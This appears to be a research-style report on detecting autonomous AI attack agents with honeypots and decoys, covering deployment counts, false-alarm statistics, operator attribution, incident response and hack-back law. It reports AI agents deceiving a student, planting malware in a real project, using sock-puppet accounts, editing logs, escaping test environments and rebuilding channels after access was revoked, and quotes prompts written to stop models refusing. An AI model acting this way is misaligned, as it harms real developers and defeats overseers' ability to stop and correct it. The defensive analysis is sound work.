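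A person working with an AI assistant doesn't fit neatly into any of Palisade's three groups. They might paste an error message into a chatbot and copy its suggestion back into the honeypot, or let an agent search the machine and take over when it finds something. The writing could match a model's template while the pauses looked human. Reworr and Volkov designed their test for autonomous agents, and they say that leaving out AI-assisted work is a limitation. A defender could record such visits as "assisted" or "unclear" instead of forcing them into one of the three groups.

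### What a model's name says about control

Even a perfect identification of the model and the harness would not show whether anyone controls the agent. The same open-weight model can run for a criminal, a security researcher or no one. The agents in *Synthetic APTs* (2026) worked on their own after a human operator sent each one a single message with a goal, a way in and limits on what it could attack. The researchers also gave the agents profiles of known hacking groups to follow, so a familiar style of attack is weak evidence of who launched it.

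Identifying the model can still help a defender decide whom to ask, though a public open-weight model may have no provider to ask. If the evidence points to a model whose weights are secret, its developer and the cloud companies that host it can search their records for matching activity. If none of them finds any, someone may have stolen the weights, the model may have copied itself out, or the identification could be wrong. A laboratory could prepare for a stolen or escaped model by making templates of its own unreleased models, which outside defenders cannot do, and comparing them with text that visitors leave on decoys elsewhere.

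## What deployed honeypots have caught and what the counts mean

Since late 2024, honeypots on the open internet have recorded many millions of contacts, but only a few visitors that were probably AI agents. The best-documented ones all worked for people who had built them or sent them.

### Palisade's fourteen candidates

The longest public record comes from the decoy login servers that Reworr and Volkov ran on ten network addresses in several countries. To attract visitors, they gave the servers sensitive-looking names such as gov-defense-dev.il and had them listed on Shodan and Censys, two search engines for exposed machines. In about three months, ending in January 2025, the servers logged 8,130,731 interactions. Palisade classed eight of these as potential agents, its term for visitors that follow an instruction planted for a language model.

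By December 2025, Reworr and Volkov's public dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents. Three of the 14, which had also replied faster than a person could, were confirmed agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues put the total at over 21 million attempts by early 2026, with the same 14 potential and three confirmed agents.

The dashboard counts attempts, so the 14 attempts may not have come from 14 different agents. They came from seven addresses, three of which made ten of the attempts. Two of those three addresses are nearly identical, so they probably belong to the same network and perhaps to the same visitor. None of the ten attempts passed the timing test, which fits a curious person playing with the trap at least as well as it fits an agent. The three confirmed cases are single attempts from Hong Kong, Poland and Singapore.

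Detections also became less frequent, with eight in the first three months and six in the next eleven or so. Most of this drop reflects lower traffic, because the servers logged about as many interactions in those eleven months as in the first three. The rate fell only from about 1.0 to 0.7 detections per million interactions, and with so few detections the difference could easily be chance. Even a real decline would not show that agents had become rarer, since newer models are better at ignoring planted instructions.

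### Decoys that pose as unprotected models

Unlike a decoy login server, a decoy model server can capture the visitor's instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that in the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack agent sent their entire working prompt to Symantec's decoy, expecting a real model to carry it out.

The prompt defined about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, exploiting web frameworks, copying databases and controlling a botnet. It allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. In a mode the operators called "Skynet", the agent was supposed to keep finding new targets, infecting them and installing cryptocurrency miners.

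Other parts of the prompt were written to stop a commercial model from refusing. They described reading passwords and keys as ordinary development work, cast the model as a fictional companion devoted to the operator, and banned words such as "illegal" and "I can't" from its code replies. A day later, a request came from a different address for the model to decode a string, which contained a script for installing mining software on camera servers.

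Symantec therefore has a detailed record of what the operators wanted, but not of an agent acting. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the honeypot did not execute the attacker's tools. The visit may not have involved a working agent, because the operators' harness was looking for a model to run on and had found a decoy.

The agent sought computing power without paying for it, as a rogue agent might need to. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec as saying that the tools for finding more leaked keys and open servers "point to a design meant to sustain itself". But people wrote the prompt and launched the agent, so it was an attack agent rather than the rogue agent of the headline. The case is better evidence that an open model server works as bait than it is of an agent going rogue.

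The decoy logged more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses between its set-up and Symantec's report on October 21. Most were searches for open models, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for configuration files. TechRadar points out that Symantec did not say how many attackers were involved. The total shows that many visitors want free access to models, but not how many are agents.

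Sysdig captured the complete design of another attack tool in June 2026 because that tool also sent its full instructions to the model with every request. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) describes findings by Zenity Labs, whose sensors detected three operators taking over exposed model servers between March and May. One operator sent a 140,000-character message to load an attack framework called Strix and aim it at a French auction site. The operator told the model not to ask permission and to keep the tool's name out of any records. Another operator loaded HexStrike AI, a set of 150 attack tools.

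Zenity counted only a small number of operators, but it described each one's method, so its count is more useful than a large total of requests for judging how people use agents. The messages Zenity recorded contain instructions to work without permission, but a person may still be watching the results, so such sensors can't easily measure autonomy.

### Amazon's two closest cases

Amazon's MadPot network has since captured the working memory of AI agents during a real attack campaign. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes the campaign, which began on October 3, 2026 and which Amazon says it disrupted on November 5. The attackers used ARTEX, the open-source framework that Roh and colleagues also tested against their decoys. The attackers' agents sent requests containing their working memory to MadPot sensors that imitated popular services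 for accessing language models.

The records named hundreds of targets. In the largest campaign, agents looked for exposed AI applications, extracted their API keys, checked which keys worked and added those to a shared pool. The agents then used the stolen keys to pay for the model requests they needed to find more. Amazon called this "a self-sustaining operation", and of these cases it is the closest to an agent that covers its own costs.

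Human operators still directed the agents, telling them which countries to search and in what order, and to favour companies' live sites over personal projects. They ruled out government domains and targets in mainland China. Amazon attributed the campaigns, with moderate confidence, to several groups linked to China. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that Amazon could not verify every outcome in the captured records. An agent may have reported a theft that never happened, so the records are better evidence of the operators' orders than of the damage.

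In the other case, the operator is unknown. It comes from a study of 12 months of MadPot data that AWS released in early December 2026. One sensor imitated an MCP server with tools for obtaining cloud credentials and running commands. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* gives the sequence:

- The visitor asked for the list of tools, and within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions it correctly used one to take decoy credentials.
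- It tested the credentials within ten seconds, then opened a second connection by SSH.
- It set up scheduled tasks to keep its access, listed storage and user accounts, and asked for a key to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.
- It tried five ways of sending out the fake data, changing its approach after each failure.

The visitor took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. AWS judged with moderate confidence that it was an autonomous agent. AWS reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing mistake, and that a fixed script could not have called tools its author had never seen.

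The speed of the first theft is fairly weak evidence that the visitor was an AI agent, because 348 milliseconds leaves little time for a model to read several descriptions and choose a tool. Palisade's test agents typically took up to 1.7 seconds to reply. A small, fast model might manage it, but so might a script that calls any tool with "credentials" in its name. The visitor's changes of strategy are more convincing, especially since its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came at those points. About a quarter of the actions followed the previous one within half a second, which could happen if a model wrote several commands at once and its harness ran them in order.

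*Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) describes the agent as acting almost alone. How much a person helped is hard to judge from 12.7 minutes of commands, and a person could have set the goal beforehand. The request for a Bedrock key doesn't show whether a person was involved either, since criminals resell access to models.

### Attacks on AI and attacks by AI

In the same AWS study, attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). Attempts against the other technologies that MadPot monitors rose by about 80%. The AI software figures include attempts by any kind of visitor, and an ordinary script can make them in bulk, so they don't measure how many attacks came from AI agents.

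The study shows that a decoy of this kind gets visitors quickly. The median wait before someone tried an AI exploit on a new sensor fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the shortest wait in 2026 was 87 seconds.

Counting visitors by the names they declare can also inflate the total. The script that took AWS keys from hrbrmstr's decoys changed its declared identity between 43 and 473 times per run. It claimed to be GPTBot, ClaudeBot, GrokBot and other AI companies' crawlers, as well as old web browsers. A defender who counted the AI names in the log would have mistaken one script for many AI visitors.

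The deployments therefore counted different things:

| Deployment | Period | What it counted | Signs of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, first results | About three months to January 2025 | 8,130,731 interactions with a login server | 8 potential agents |
| Palisade, dashboard | To December 2025 | 16,629,593 interactions | 14 potential agents, 3 of them confirmed |
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 attack sessions against exposed AI systems | No figure given |
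| Zenity Labs | March to May 2026 | 3 operators taking over model servers | Instructions for automated attack tools |
| Symantec | To October 2026 | More than 127,000 requests to a decoy model | Instructions for one agent |
| MadPot | Third quarter of 2026 | 6.2 million attempts to exploit AI software | No count of agents |

The GreyNoise figure, which Infobae reports, covers two large campaigns to map exposed systems, so it could represent very few attackers. Palisade's totals have a similar problem, since the busiest address on its dashboard made 156,368 attempts, more than all the requests Symantec's decoy received. The ratio of agents to interactions mostly measures how persistently bots guess passwords.

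### How many flags could be false

A test's false-alarm rate is the share of visitors other than AI agents that it wrongly flags as agents. Reworr and Volkov give no such rate for their test, and they say that larger experiments are needed to refine it against false positives. A very low rate would still matter at this scale. If the test wrongly flagged one interaction in a million, the expected number of false flags in their first three months would be

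8,130,731 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 8.1.

The decoys would have produced about eight flags even if no AI agent had visited, and Palisade found eight. Those flags weren't necessarily false. A script has no obvious reason to send the command "cat8193", so the true rate of false flags may be much lower. But a script that copies text from the screen could set off the test, and so could a person who had read the command, which Palisade has published.

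Suppose that four real agents visited during those months and the test caught half of them. The share of flags that point to real agents is

A × s / (A × s + N × f),

where A is the number of agents, s is the share of them that the test catches, N is the number of other interactions and f is the false-alarm rate. Two true flags among about ten in total make this share about 20%, so four out of five flags would be wrong.

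A second test can improve this a great deal. Suppose it recognises 80% of the agents that passed the first test and wrongly accepts only 1% of other visitors. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the false flags almost disappear:

| Test | Expected true flags | Expected false flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 2 | 8.1 | 20% |
| Both tests, with independent mistakes | 1.6 | 0.08 | 95% |
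| Both tests, if the second accepts half of the first test's false alarms | 1.6 | 4.1 | 28% |

The last row shows what happens when the two tests are not independent. The second test still accepts only 1% of ordinary visitors, but the visitors that the first test wrongly accepted are not ordinary, so the combined error rate depends on how often the second test is wrong about them.

Palisade's timing check would be an excellent second test if the false alarms came from people typing slowly, but nearly useless if they came from fast scripts that copy text. Two tests that both look for fluent writing would also share a weakness, because a person pasting from a chatbot could pass both.

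The calculation also treats each interaction as an independent chance of a false alarm. But a script that triggers the test once will probably trigger it every time it returns, so false alarms would come in clusters. Palisade's ten repeated attempts from three addresses may be an example. Counting each visitor once would help, although one visitor can use many addresses.

To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million, a researcher would need about three million independent contacts from visitors known not to be agents, with no flags among them. An easier, indirect check would be to run some decoys that display the word "cat8193" without asking anyone to send it. Visitors that send it to those decoys are probably copying text rather than following an instruction.

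Larger networks need a test with an even lower false-alarm rate. MadPot records nearly two billion interactions a day, so a rate of one in a million would give its analysts about 2,000 false flags daily. At the same rate, Symantec's decoy would have produced about 0.1 false flags in its whole run. Symantec's finding barely depends on this rate, because no ordinary script would send 74 tool definitions to a model by accident.

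### No reported catch of an agent without an operator

None of these deployments had publicly reported catching an agent with no operator by early December 2026. The visit to Amazon's decoy MCP server is the only well-documented case in which the operator's role is still unresolved, and AWS claimed only that the agent was autonomous.

News about autonomous attacks often blurs this distinction. In November 2026, Google said it had seen attackers use language models to find and exploit flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the evidence came from the attackers' own exposed server, not from a honeypot. The server held a framework called exploit_agent, which compares a web application's code before and after a patch to find the flaw, then writes and runs an exploit. Its configuration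 file had comments in Russian, and data from victims suggested that the operator was interested in French websites. The system could attack without approval each time, but a person had set it up for a purpose.

Agents that exceeded their instructions have mostly been discovered by means other than honeypots. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic initially found three runs in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems. It could calculate a rate, about one run in 47,000, because it had a record of every run. Honeypot owners have no comparable total because they see only the agents that reach their honeypots.

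A rogue agent may also have touched a decoy already and left a log that its owner filed under ordinary crime.

### What a lack of hits can rule out

Even if defenders could recognise every rogue agent that touched a decoy, seeing none would not mean that none existed. Suppose each agent has a probability *p* of touching a decoy during a year, independently of the others. With *n* agents, the chance that the decoys record no hits is

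(1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, 100 agents would produce no hits in 37% of such years, and about 300 agents would produce none in 5%. A year without hits is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any number of agents from zero to about 300. This upper limit is not evidence that hundreds of agents exist.

| Chance that each agent touches a decoy | Most agents compatible with no hits |
|---|---|
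| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 |

When p is small, the limit is about 3/p. If the defender recognises only half of the agents that touch a decoy, p halves and the limit for the 1% case rises to about 600.

Nobody knows *p* for rogue agents, but it must depend heavily on how they behave. Infobae cites a count by SentinelLabs and Censys of 175,000 publicly accessible servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. If defenders added 100 convincing decoys and an agent picked servers at random, it would have about a 1% chance of touching a decoy after trying 18 servers and about a 94% chance after trying 5,000. A lack of hits would then be strong evidence against the presence of even one agent that tries thousands of servers, but only weak evidence against agents that find a usable server quickly and stop looking.

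The calculation fails if the agents are not independent. Copies of one model in one harness may all avoid the same decoy for the same reason. Let *q* be the chance that every copy recognises the decoys and stays away. The chance of no hits becomes

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ,

which never falls below *q*, however many copies there are. If *q* is 10%, a year of silence can't rule out any number of agents at the 95% level. Adding more decoys of the same design would not lower that floor, though decoys of different kinds might.

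## Deciding whether anyone controls the agent, and what to do next

Recognising an AI agent doesn't show whether a person can still stop it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues call this problem unsolved. They contrast agents under human control with agents outside it, but control comes in degrees. One operator may approve every step, while another sets a goal and looks at the results the next day. A third may have an off switch but not know there is a reason to use it. None of these agents is rogue, but a rogue agent could leave the same record on a decoy.

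The starting odds also count against any claim to have found a rogue agent, because nearly all of the well-documented agents that have reached decoys had operators. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one autonomous agent in 1,000 has none. New evidence changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | no operator) / P(evidence | operator).

If 90% of rogue agents would work through the night without a break, but only 45% of agents with an operator would, then seeing an agent do so doubles the odds that nobody controls it, from 1:999 to 2:999. The chance that nobody controls it is still only about 1 in 500. Getting from 1:999 to even odds would take evidence about a thousand times as likely to come from an agent without an operator as from one with an operator. A decoy alone is unlikely to record evidence nearly that strong, so its owner needs help from people who can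 see more than the decoy records.

### Instructions, pauses, payments and logs

The most direct evidence of an operator is captured instructions, such as the prompt that Symantec's decoy model received. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that a decoy might also get an agent to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before anything else) or upload its own configuration and code. Such text can show what someone wanted and what limits they set, but only at the time they wrote it. The operator may since have lost access to the server while the agent keeps running. Another agent may also have written the instructions, because agents write instructions for the helper agents they start.

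Pauses are a weaker clue. If an agent stops at decision points, a person may be reviewing its output before it continues. But a model can also take longer over a hard decision, and a busy provider can delay any reply. The visitor to Amazon's decoy tool server paused longest when it changed strategy, which could reflect either human review or a harder decision. A pattern over several days would be better evidence, since an operator who approves steps only during working hours would leave regular gaps. A record without gaps shows only that nobody was approving each step.

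If an agent runs on a rented server, the cloud provider's records may also lead to an operator, since they normally include an account, a payment method and logins. Finding no paying customer is only weak evidence that nobody controls the agent. The attackers whose campaign Amazon disrupted in November used stolen keys to make model requests, but people were still choosing which countries to search. Finding a paying customer doesn't prove that anyone is supervising the agent either, because a company may keep paying for a forgotten server on which an agent is still running. The company can switch that agent off once someone points it out.

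A model provider's logs are usually the strongest evidence. They can contain the agent's instructions and show whether it received new ones while it worked. But outsiders have to trust the provider's reading of the logs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues complain that Anthropic's alert about GTG-1002 did not substantiate the claim that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic also did not define how it had measured the agent's 80 to 90% share of the work.

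If every provider looks and finds nothing, the agent may be running on a private copy of an open-weight model, but most such agents probably still belong to somebody.

### Identifiers that name a responsible person

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require or encourage identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, starting with healthcare and finance. An identifier would be a lasting credential that the receiving system can verify cryptographically. It would come with details of who is responsible for the agent, which people or agents passed the task to it, and what it is allowed to do.

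In a hypothetical example, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer and then starts requesting the patient's past insurance records, which its declared task does not cover. The insurer blocks the agent, warns other healthcare organisations and contacts the hospital. Hospital staff find that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent, and they shut it down.

If an agent presented a valid identifier, the decoy's owner would likewise know whom to call, which could quickly resolve many hits from out-of-scope agents. Parts of such a system already exist. Web Bot Auth, a protocol from the internet company Cloudflare, lets operators sign their agents' web requests. Microsoft's Entra lets a company mark one of its own agents as compromised. But dozens of incompatible formats are emerging, and current proposals are better at verifying who operates an agent than what code it is running. An agent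 that uses an ordinary web browser also has no straightforward way to present an identifier.

For now, the lack of an identifier is very weak evidence of anything, because even lawful agents may hide what they are. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Staufer and colleagues in which six of 30 agents tried to pass as human web users. If nearly all lawful agents carried identifiers, an agent without one would stand out, but it could still be a criminal's attack agent. An agent that kept working under an identifier its operator had revoked would be more suspicious, because the operator would have disowned it. The decoy's owner would still have to rule out a thief using a copied credential.

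### The agent that argued with a student

In July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing acted against real people for three days before the institute noticed. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. They ran seven models a total of 122 times. They deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

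In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, one Mythos 5 agent found that a real developer's email address used a domain name it had already seen in its test system's records. The agent wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's open-source program, myNetwork, would give it control of a target in the range (SC Media, 2026). It created a GitHub account and submitted an update containing hidden malware. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

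Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware while looking for projects to work on and posted a warning. The agent denied the accusation. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then replaced the malicious code with a new variant while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. It also created a second account that posed as an independent user and defended the update.

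Demir began to doubt himself. He ran the code in an isolated environment, confirmed that it was malicious and stood by his warning. The developer then rejected the update. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters in an interview that appears in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*. Demir learned that it was an AI agent only when AISI contacted him.

AISI's security team discovered the activity on July 28, when it noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, and stopped every run within an hour. Because AISI could stop them, these were out-of-scope agents throughout, even before anyone there knew about the activity.

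The summer's other incidents had different causes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin notes that OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, while Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident. He sees the lack of monitoring as the common failure.

### What a decoy's owner could have concluded

If the agent had submitted its malware to a decoy software project, the project's owner would have seen two new accounts, connections through Tor or other proxies, and fluent replies to every objection. An attack agent or a criminal using a chatbot could have left the same record. A test of writing style might have pointed to Mythos 5. That would have been a good reason to call Anthropic, but it would not have shown who was in control.

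Some of the agents' behaviour would have looked like that of a rogue agent. After GitHub suspended one account, an agent appealed. The agent that argued with Demir considered returning under a new identity. One agent left accounts and instructions for reusing them, which later agents found and used. The accounts were passing between separate runs that AISI had started, but an outsider might have taken this for a single agent that had survived for days and was resisting removal.

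One agent also left a public clue that this was a test when it offered on GitHub to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. An owner who found that message could reasonably have suspected an evaluation or a hacking competition. Without it, the owner could have concluded at most that the visitor was probably an AI agent with an unknown operator.

The agent's own account might not have settled the matter either. In reasoning that iTnews quotes, the agent judged that GitHub was probably real, yet it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. AISI is still uncertain how far the agent understood that its actions affected real people. If an owner had got the agent to explain its purpose, it might have honestly described a fictional scenario.

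### The first hours after a hit

The owner doesn't have to know who controls the agent before responding. The first task is to copy logs, messages, uploaded files and exact times to a place the visitor can't reach. The US Department of Justice's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2018) also advises victims to make an exact copy of affected machines. In the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier activity, and AISI and GitHub later removed material the agents had left behind. Reuters confirmed Demir's account from archived messages and emails.

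Next, the owner should check whether the visitor belongs to a known test. The owner should first ask the company's own security testers, then the developer of any model that the record points to and public bodies such as AISI, and should give them any names of challenges or fictional companies that the agent mentioned. Asking is probably the fastest way to stop the agent if the right operator answers. A denial is less useful, because AISI could honestly have denied knowing about the attack on myNetwork until July 28. The owner should therefore not wait long for answers before contacting anyone else.

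The model provider and the cloud company need enough detail, such as network addresses, times and samples of the agent's writing, to find the activity in their own records. The honeypot's owner should ask who holds the account and whether that person can stop the agent. If the traffic came from a hijacked machine, the machine's owner is a victim and needs a warning too. The cloud company may be able to save a copy of the machine before shutting it down, which would preserve evidence of the agent's instructions.

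The next step is to revoke access by cancelling the keys, accounts and permissions that the agent used. It is best to do this everywhere at once, because an agent that loses one route may find another. According to Scientific American, after OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials and deleted the message board they were using in its internal systems, the agents built a new one by another method. If the agent is already harming someone, revoking access has to come before the enquiries.

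Finally, the owner should share indicators, the details that help other defenders recognise the same agent. An agent can easily change its network address or rewrite a file, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues give addresses and file details low priority. They prefer descriptions of the agent's methods and tools, which are harder to change. They also want alerts to name the exact model version and say how much of the work the agent did by itself. It would help to add whether anyone had looked for an operator, and where, so that readers don't mistake "operator unknown" for "no operator".

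### An exchange for reports and a scale for warnings

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose sharing such reports through an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), a worldwide body that the AI industry would run for the public's benefit. Model providers and cloud companies would send it signs of malicious agents. The exchange would look for links between these signs, warn likely victims and coordinate action to stop the agents.

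Their model is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to combat fraud. It has grown from 40 million shared signals to more than 700 million, about 60% of which were new to the organisations that received them. A programme for North American electricity companies, covering about 70% of the market, suggests that sharing could be faster. Its members install devices that automatically send network activity data to a central team of analysts. ACE could similarly place sensors where its members receive requests to their models, or connect decoys on many members' platforms.

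The exchange could help determine whether anyone controls the agent by collecting reports from providers that the agent isn't using their services. One such report means little, but the same report from every large provider would narrow the search considerably. Even then, Mittelsteadt and colleagues concede that agents running open-weight models on independent machines would be hard to detect under any scheme. Companies may also hesitate to share conversations and other private data, or worry about breaking competition law. The exchange is still a proposal and has no confirmed funder.

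A body like this would need a common way to say how serious a report is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven signs that an AI system may be escaping control:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals
- manipulating people
- deception
- acting to avoid shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation
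- pursuing unintended goals in new situations
- a gradual change in the model or its behaviour

Six warning levels describe how widespread and serious these signs are:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
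| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms and corrections fail, with harm on a large scale |

The AISI case does not fit this scale neatly. It took place during an evaluation, which suggests level 1, although the targets were real. The agent also deceived people, manipulated a public discussion and hid what it had done, which are features of level 4. A decoy's owner would have even more trouble choosing a level, because the lower ones depend on whether the agent came from a test. Reporting the signs first, and assigning a level once someone has found the operator or searched thoroughly for one, would be more practical.

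The scale also measures more than the presence of rogue agents. A series of out-of-scope agents could raise the level even if each one's operator stopped it within an hour.

### Striking back through the decoy

Some decoys can give a defender access to the attacking machine, which may hold evidence the decoy lacks, including the agent's instructions and the keys to its model account.

Mantis, the 2024 system by Pasquini and colleagues, could strike back at an attacking agent by keeping it busy until its resources ran out, or by giving the defender access to the attacker's machine. Mantis relied on planted instructions, which many newer models ignore.

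Ignoring planted instructions may not be enough to protect an attacker. In November 2026, the security company NebuSec published ArtexPot, a set of decoys for the attack framework ARTEX. The Japanese technology site @IT reports that direct prompt injections failed in all eight attempts, but the decoys took full control of the container, the closed-off software environment where ARTEX ran, in 33 of 36 runs. They succeeded in all 18 runs with a DeepSeek model and 15 of 18 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The fastest takeover took 27 seconds.

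In eight more runs with a new decoy, NebuSec took control within three minutes each time, and no agent noticed during the six to ten minutes of observation. Some agents in the tests reported the break-in to their own system as a weakness in the target's system.

NebuSec tested only one version of one framework in these runs, but the decoys have also worked outside the laboratory. The company put them on its public website on November 15, and on November 30 it gained access to visiting attack tools in five confirmed sessions. Two sessions involved ARTEX, and three involved an unidentified framework. This access was more limited than in the laboratory, and NebuSec did not confirm that it had reached the computers outside the containers.

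ARTEX's container held the keys to the attacker's model account, so breaking into it could help identify the agent's operator. But that person may never have chosen the decoy as a target. In six of the 36 test runs, agents went beyond their assigned targets, and some contacted real websites and cloud services.

Private defenders have little legal room to strike back. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation, or to send code that intentionally damages one. The act exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies but has no similar exemption for private victims. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also criminalises unauthorised access and unauthorised acts that impair a computer, including reckless ones.

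If a defender builds a file to break into the agent's machine, the argument that the agent chose to collect it looks weak, because the machine's owner never agreed to the break-in.

American lawmakers have considered giving defenders wider rights. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allowed companies to take "defensive measures", but not ones that gave unauthorised access to other people's systems or substantially harmed them. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would have given some defenders a legal defence for acting outside their own networks. Members of Congress introduced it in 2017 and 2019, but neither version passed.

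The Justice Department's guide tells victims not to access or damage a system that appears to be attacking them. It warns that doing so is probably illegal whatever the motive, and that many attacks come through machines belonging to other victims. The risk of harming another victim is greatest with rogue agents, because an agent with no budget would probably be using somebody else's computer, while an attack agent may run on its operator's own server. Disabling that computer could interrupt a hospital's records or a family's internet connection while other copies of the agent kept running elsewhere. If one of AISI's agents had set off such a decoy and the defender had retaliated, the defender could have broken into a British government research system.

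Authorities can get a court order to act on hijacked machines. In December 2023, the FBI used one to remove malware from hundreds of American routers that the Volt Typhoon group had taken over. This took far longer than an automatic counterattack would have, but a judge had reviewed the plan and the FBI had tested its commands first. A decoy's owner can help by giving investigators a good record of the agent's activity. Keeping an agent busy on the owner's own decoy is much safer legally than entering someone else's machine.

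### Moving a caught agent into a simulation

The pseudonymous writer Ozyrus has suggested moving a caught agent into a simulation, where it could keep acting without affecting anything real. Roh and colleagues did this on a small scale when they sent attackers to an isolated copy of an application. A larger simulation might include imitation banks, cloud companies and people, and could show what the agent does after it gets the resources it wants. If nobody contacted the agent or changed its goal, that would be some evidence that it had no operator. Moving the agent into a simulation might also lead to less harm than blocking it, because a blocked agent could move to another target.

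The main difficulty is that a decoy usually receives only an agent's commands. The model and harness run elsewhere, so the decoy's owner can change what the agent sees in one session but can't move the agent itself. The agent can leave, use other connections at the same time, or start more copies. An attack agent's operator could also notice that the results were false.

The idea is more practical if an agent installs itself on the decoy, as Air and colleagues' agents did on the servers they broke into. The owner would then have a complete copy of the agent, including its weights, and could cut its outside connections, pause it and run it again under different conditions. An AI laboratory could do the same with an agent caught on its own systems. Other copies might still be running elsewhere, so the owner would have to notify providers before starting a long study.

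A convincing simulation would also be expensive, and an agent that recognized it as a simulation might hide what it would otherwise do. Simulations could put people outside them at risk too. AISI's agent already seems to have mistaken real developers for part of an exercise. If simulations became a common response to rogue agents, other agents might learn about them from published accounts and have more reason to doubt that the people they were deceiving were real.

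## How traps are missed, recognised or turned against their owner

A rogue agent may get what it needs without encountering a decoy. It could earn money and rent processors openly from an ordinary cloud company, or a sympathetic person could give it a server. It could also run on equipment that nobody has thought to imitate. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore recommend honeypots as one layer of detection and warn against relying on them alone.

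### Agents that never meet a decoy

More decoys won't catch an agent that pays for its cloud services. The cloud company's payment and account records are a better place to look, although an agent on a donated server may look like an ordinary customer there.

Planted information can sometimes catch agents that decoy machines miss. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that fake public information can leave detectable traces in an attack if an agent reads it while researching a target. For example, a company's website could list a fictitious employee, and a message to that employee's address would show that someone had used the page, even if the sender never connected to a decoy server. Stoll's fictitious secretary worked similarly. But no decoy can reach a system that works entirely offline, such as a model writing malicious code from what it learned in training.

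For agents that do search for resources, the chance of a hit depends on how many decoys there are and how different they are. If an agent has a chance *c* of touching each of *k* decoys, and these chances are independent, the probability that it touches at least one is

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ.

With 20 decoys and a 5% chance for each, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The chances are not independent if all the decoys share a design. Suppose half of all agents recognise the design and avoid every copy. Only the other half can be caught, so coverage falls to 32%, and adding more copies can never raise it above 50%. Different designs can:

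| Number of decoys | One design that no agent recognises | One design that half of agents recognise | Five designs, each recognised by half of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 32% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 86% |

The last column optimistically assumes that recognising one design makes an agent no more likely to recognise the others. Even under this assumption, variety adds little with only 20 decoys, because most agents would miss any given design. It matters much more for a large network.

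Language models have made it easier to vary decoys, since they can plan separate ones for each application, as they did for Roh and colleagues. In their last experiment, all 20 plans passed the automatic checks. But in the basic version of the system, the decoy links on every application carried the same default label, which appeared in the attacker's records in 40 of 58 runs. An agent that had learned the label could have recognised those links on any application. The expanded version changed the label for each run.

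Traps can also miss some members of a group of agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, five attacking agents explored the same service. Three of them used a decoy key and lost their access 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it, while the other two kept theirs. The gateway blocked only agents that had used the key, to avoid harming innocent clients. One hit shows that agents are present, but stopping the group requires linking its other members to the one that was caught.

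### Recognising a decoy and using it anyway

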